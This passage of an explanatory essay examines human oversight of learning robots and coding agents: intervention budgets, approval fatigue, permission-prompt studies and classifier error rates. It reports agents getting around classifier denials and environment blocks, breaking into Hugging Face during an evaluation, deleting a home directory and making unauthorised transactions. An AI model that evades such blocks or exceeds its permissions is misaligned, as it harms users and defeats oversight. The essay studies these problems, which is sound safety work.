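The budget limits the number of requests but not how long each one takes. In successful training episodes, the person performed about 42% of all actions, compared with 11% under LazyDAgger, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. That is acceptable if interruptions are the person's main burden, as Hoque and colleagues assume, but it is a lot of work for a nominal budget of 1%.

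They then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching game that required concentration. The continuous-watching method left them no time for the game.

| Method | Who decides when to help | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
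| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | no game |

The participants completed more tasks when ThriftyDAgger asked for help than when they watched all three robots themselves. They found SafeDAgger more frustrating, probably because it interrupted them often. In other settings, too many requests can lead to approval fatigue, where people approve them without checking.

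A fixed budget is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes, though. The risk threshold selects the riskiest 1% of states, regardless of how many are dangerous. If 3% are dangerous, about two-thirds of them fall below the threshold, and the robot will ask about those only if they are novel. The theoretical algorithms limit the danger first and make as many queries as that requires. The robots in the study also waited about 26 steps on average for help, which was safe for them but would not be for a moving car.

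### Correcting a robot while it learns

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) returns to having an overseer watch, but for a much shorter time. Its system, HIL-SERL, trains real robot arms by reinforcement learning. A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it goes wrong. The robot learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts.

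Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, including inserting a memory card into a motherboard (1.5 hours) and fitting a car dashboard with two arms (2 hours). Threading a flexible timing belt over pulleys took 6 hours. The trained robots succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each individual task. In the training runs that Luo and colleagues plotted, the share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end.

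The corrections help the robot learn. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. It still reached 100% on a third task, flipping an object in a pan.

The evidence that they make training safer is weaker. Luo and colleagues recommend intervening when the robot is heading for a state it cannot recover from, but also when it is merely stuck. They mainly measure success, speed and the intervention rate, none of which counts accidents. A separate low-level controller is meant to keep the robot safe even when it explores with random actions. Luo and colleagues also found that the robot improves faster if the person makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore, and they warn against long interventions that complete the task for it. Someone overseeing the robot only to prevent harm might intervene much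 more often.

They did not use live corrections for one task, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, because they considered human feedback during training impractical. The whip moves very fast, so this looks like the speed obstacle from the 2016 proposal, although here a mistake only knocks over some blocks.

### Letting a program decide when to step in

Several systems from 2026 try to automate the operator's job in HIL-SERL. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which uses fixed geometric rules to correct the robot. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of a single recorded demonstration, AutoSERL guides it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These corrections stop once the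 robot can complete the task with few of them.

AutoSERL reached a perfect score at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. Hanging up a spoon took 35 minutes of training instead of 70. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration cannot show the robot how to recover from many different kinds of failure.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a learned model. The model estimates the robot's progress and steps in when it stalls for some time. It then retrieves a promising state from earlier attempts and steers the robot towards it. Across five tasks, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. The model detects unproductive behaviour rather than danger, because the researchers consider safe but unproductive attempts to be the main reason people have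 to intervene.

That model learns before the robot's training begins and then stays fixed. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, keeps learning alongside the robot. At each decision point, it chooses among the robot's own policy, a return to a demonstrated path, and a program that assembles prepared movements for the task. It regularly makes the robot work unaided for a while to check how much the robot has improved. On a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time early in training and 91% by the end.

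The researchers compared all four systems on five tasks with a real robot arm:

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

In one AutoSERL attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring. The program guided the robot back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

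People and programs together controlled 56% of the steps under UniIntervene++, so the 0.77% does not mean that the robot learned almost unaided. Most of the corrections moved from the person to the programs. When the researchers removed the program with the prepared movements, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The 0.77% also leaves out time spent watching. Most human takeovers came early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states, and a person can only step in then if they are paying attention.

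## Permission prompts for coding agents: what human approval catches

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task by reading files, editing code and running commands on the user's computer. Before some of these actions, it shows the user a prompt and waits for permission. Millions of users now decide whether to approve risky actions this way. In a test with more than a thousand people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

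### How a coding agent asks

The user gives the agent a task, such as removing old build files and recompiling a program. The model responds with a request to read a file, change one or run a command. A surrounding program, the harness, checks the request against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user to approve it. The harness returns the result to the model, which makes its next request. A session can include hundreds of these steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts of this kind in 15 of the 21 agent products it surveyed.

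A permission prompt is a query with the user as overseer, but the harness usually triggers it, not the model. As a result, the model doesn't need to recognize danger, and the user sees many prompts about harmless commands.

Unlike the agents in the previous sections, a deployed coding agent has finished training and is no longer exploring, but it can still misjudge what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in a project file. In one project it deletes only build files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

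Coding agents do explore during training, so the 2016 proposal would apply most directly there, but laboratories appear to have published little about people approving actions at that stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to add isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated system that monitors the company's internal work with the model and alerts people who can stop a job. This is closer to intervention than to a query, because nobody has to approve an action before the agent takes it.

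### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The figure was 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March. Anthropic attributes such high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer too many prompts stop reading them.

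The approval rate alone cannot show this. If 3% of the prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything. But a user may reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

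*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general, but they suggest that people who check the code an agent writes don't necessarily check its commands.

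### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in the user's place in auto mode.

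The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to spot. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

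The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

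### The classifier as a blocker

Auto mode's classifier is a language model that screens the agent's commands, the same job the blocker did in the 2017 Atari experiment. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The harness automatically allows tools that only read or search files, and actions that the user's narrow rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse with version control. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run unchecked.

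Anthropic describes a classifier that reviews actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reconsiders the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead the classifier to approve an action.

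Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | False negatives, 52 real dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Unlike the Atari researchers, Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, because stopping one harmless action in twelve would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

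The 17% is about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. It also shows that people sometimes stop real dangers.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a proposed code change might overwrite the project's shared history. Whether the request covered that action depends on what the user meant, and a person would often have to ask.

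### What the agent does after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

This is one answer to the problem, raised in 2016, of what an agent should do while it waits. The agent usually doesn't have to wait, because it can continue by another route, and a false positive leads to one extra attempt. Stopping is also safer for a coding agent than for a diving quadcopter, since files on a disk stay as they are. But an agent that pauses halfway through converting a live database could still cause trouble.

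But each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss something. If it had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Its mistakes on similar commands are probably related, which would lower that figure.

The arrangement also depends on the agent accepting the refusal. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a similar feature of its coding agent Codex, in runs that began just after Auto-review had denied an action. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, the obstacle was a warning from the work environment, such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes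 and that its other safeguards were off.

### How far the tester study can be trusted

Anthropic benefits from the finding that prompts work badly, because it sells Claude Code and auto mode lets customers run it for longer without interruption. The testers were also paid to complete tasks in a test environment, and developers whose own files are at risk may read prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

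Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the tester study, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. In March it acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. The study does not contradict this advice, because it measured how paid testers handled a stream of routine prompts and has no data on engineers checking one change to a system they know well.

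Evidence from outside the company comes from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, automatic approval let the agent act without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

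In the reports, users turning prompts off caused trouble more often than users misunderstanding them. However, the reports can't show how often prompts work, because people rarely report a disaster they prevented.

### Showing what a command would do

A typical prompt shows the user a command. To judge it, the user has to work out what it would do, which may depend on code the prompt does not show. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

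Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better permission prompt helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send it. The recipient and filename look fine, so a user reading the prompt would see nothing wrong unless it also showed where the file's contents came from.

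Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four designs:

| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

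Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from organising that information around the consequence could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants a good reason to stay alert that someone answering mostly harmless prompts all day doesn't have. Participants also took twice as long per decision with the best design as with the simplest, which is a serious drawback when an agent asks dozens of times a day.

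People also did better with plain descriptions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. But they answered only 18 prompts, and the two studies measured different things. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed and many users might welcome.

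Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

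Other researchers want to observe a command's effects before it is judged. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A language model then compares the recorded effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

On tasks with destructive code hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result does not measure the version Anthropic ships.

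Zhong and colleagues use a similar idea to reduce the number of prompts. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes, and the user reviews all the changes together at the end. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes.

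Deleting a file is then no longer catastrophic, because the original still exists. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The user therefore has fewer decisions to make in advance, mostly about irreversible actions.

### When more prompts make things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask how many actions an agent should send for review. The simulated reviewer catches every danger until they reach their capacity, C. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

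r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C set to 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum after 65 reviews. Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a language model and a set of rules had scored for risk. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer saw only the 64% with the highest risk scores, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions were no longer reviewed.

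The simulation shows that extra prompts can lower safety if reviewers tire in this way, but it does not show that real people do. Anthropic's testers got worse with more prompts, but they were far less reliable at the start than Turan's simulated reviewer. If their results are typical, showing fewer prompts could raise the catch rate from about 5% to 17%, and further improvement would require better prompts or more attentive reviewers.

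### Whether an agent knows when to ask

Some agents decide for themselves when to ask for approval, so their record tests how well they meet the 2016 challenge of judging risk. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and use online accounts, to seek confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of its predecessor, Operator. ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

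OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted some correct behaviour as failures. But the test does not measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every action would score 100%.

The 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports harmful outcomes instead. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user.

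| Share of tests with an unwanted outcome | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, any kind | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and a small one to GPT-6 Astra, which was already more careful without it. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The test rates are also not directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which measure how often the agent asked.

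Asking for approval before a dangerous action helps only if the user considers the request carefully. If an agent asked before 91% of dangerous actions, and its user refused 13.6% of those requests as Anthropic's testers did, approval would stop only about 12% of the dangerous actions. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from very different tasks. For sensitive websites such as banks and email accounts, OpenAI added Watch Mode to ChatGPT agent as a further check. It pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation, so someone should at least be present when the agent acts.
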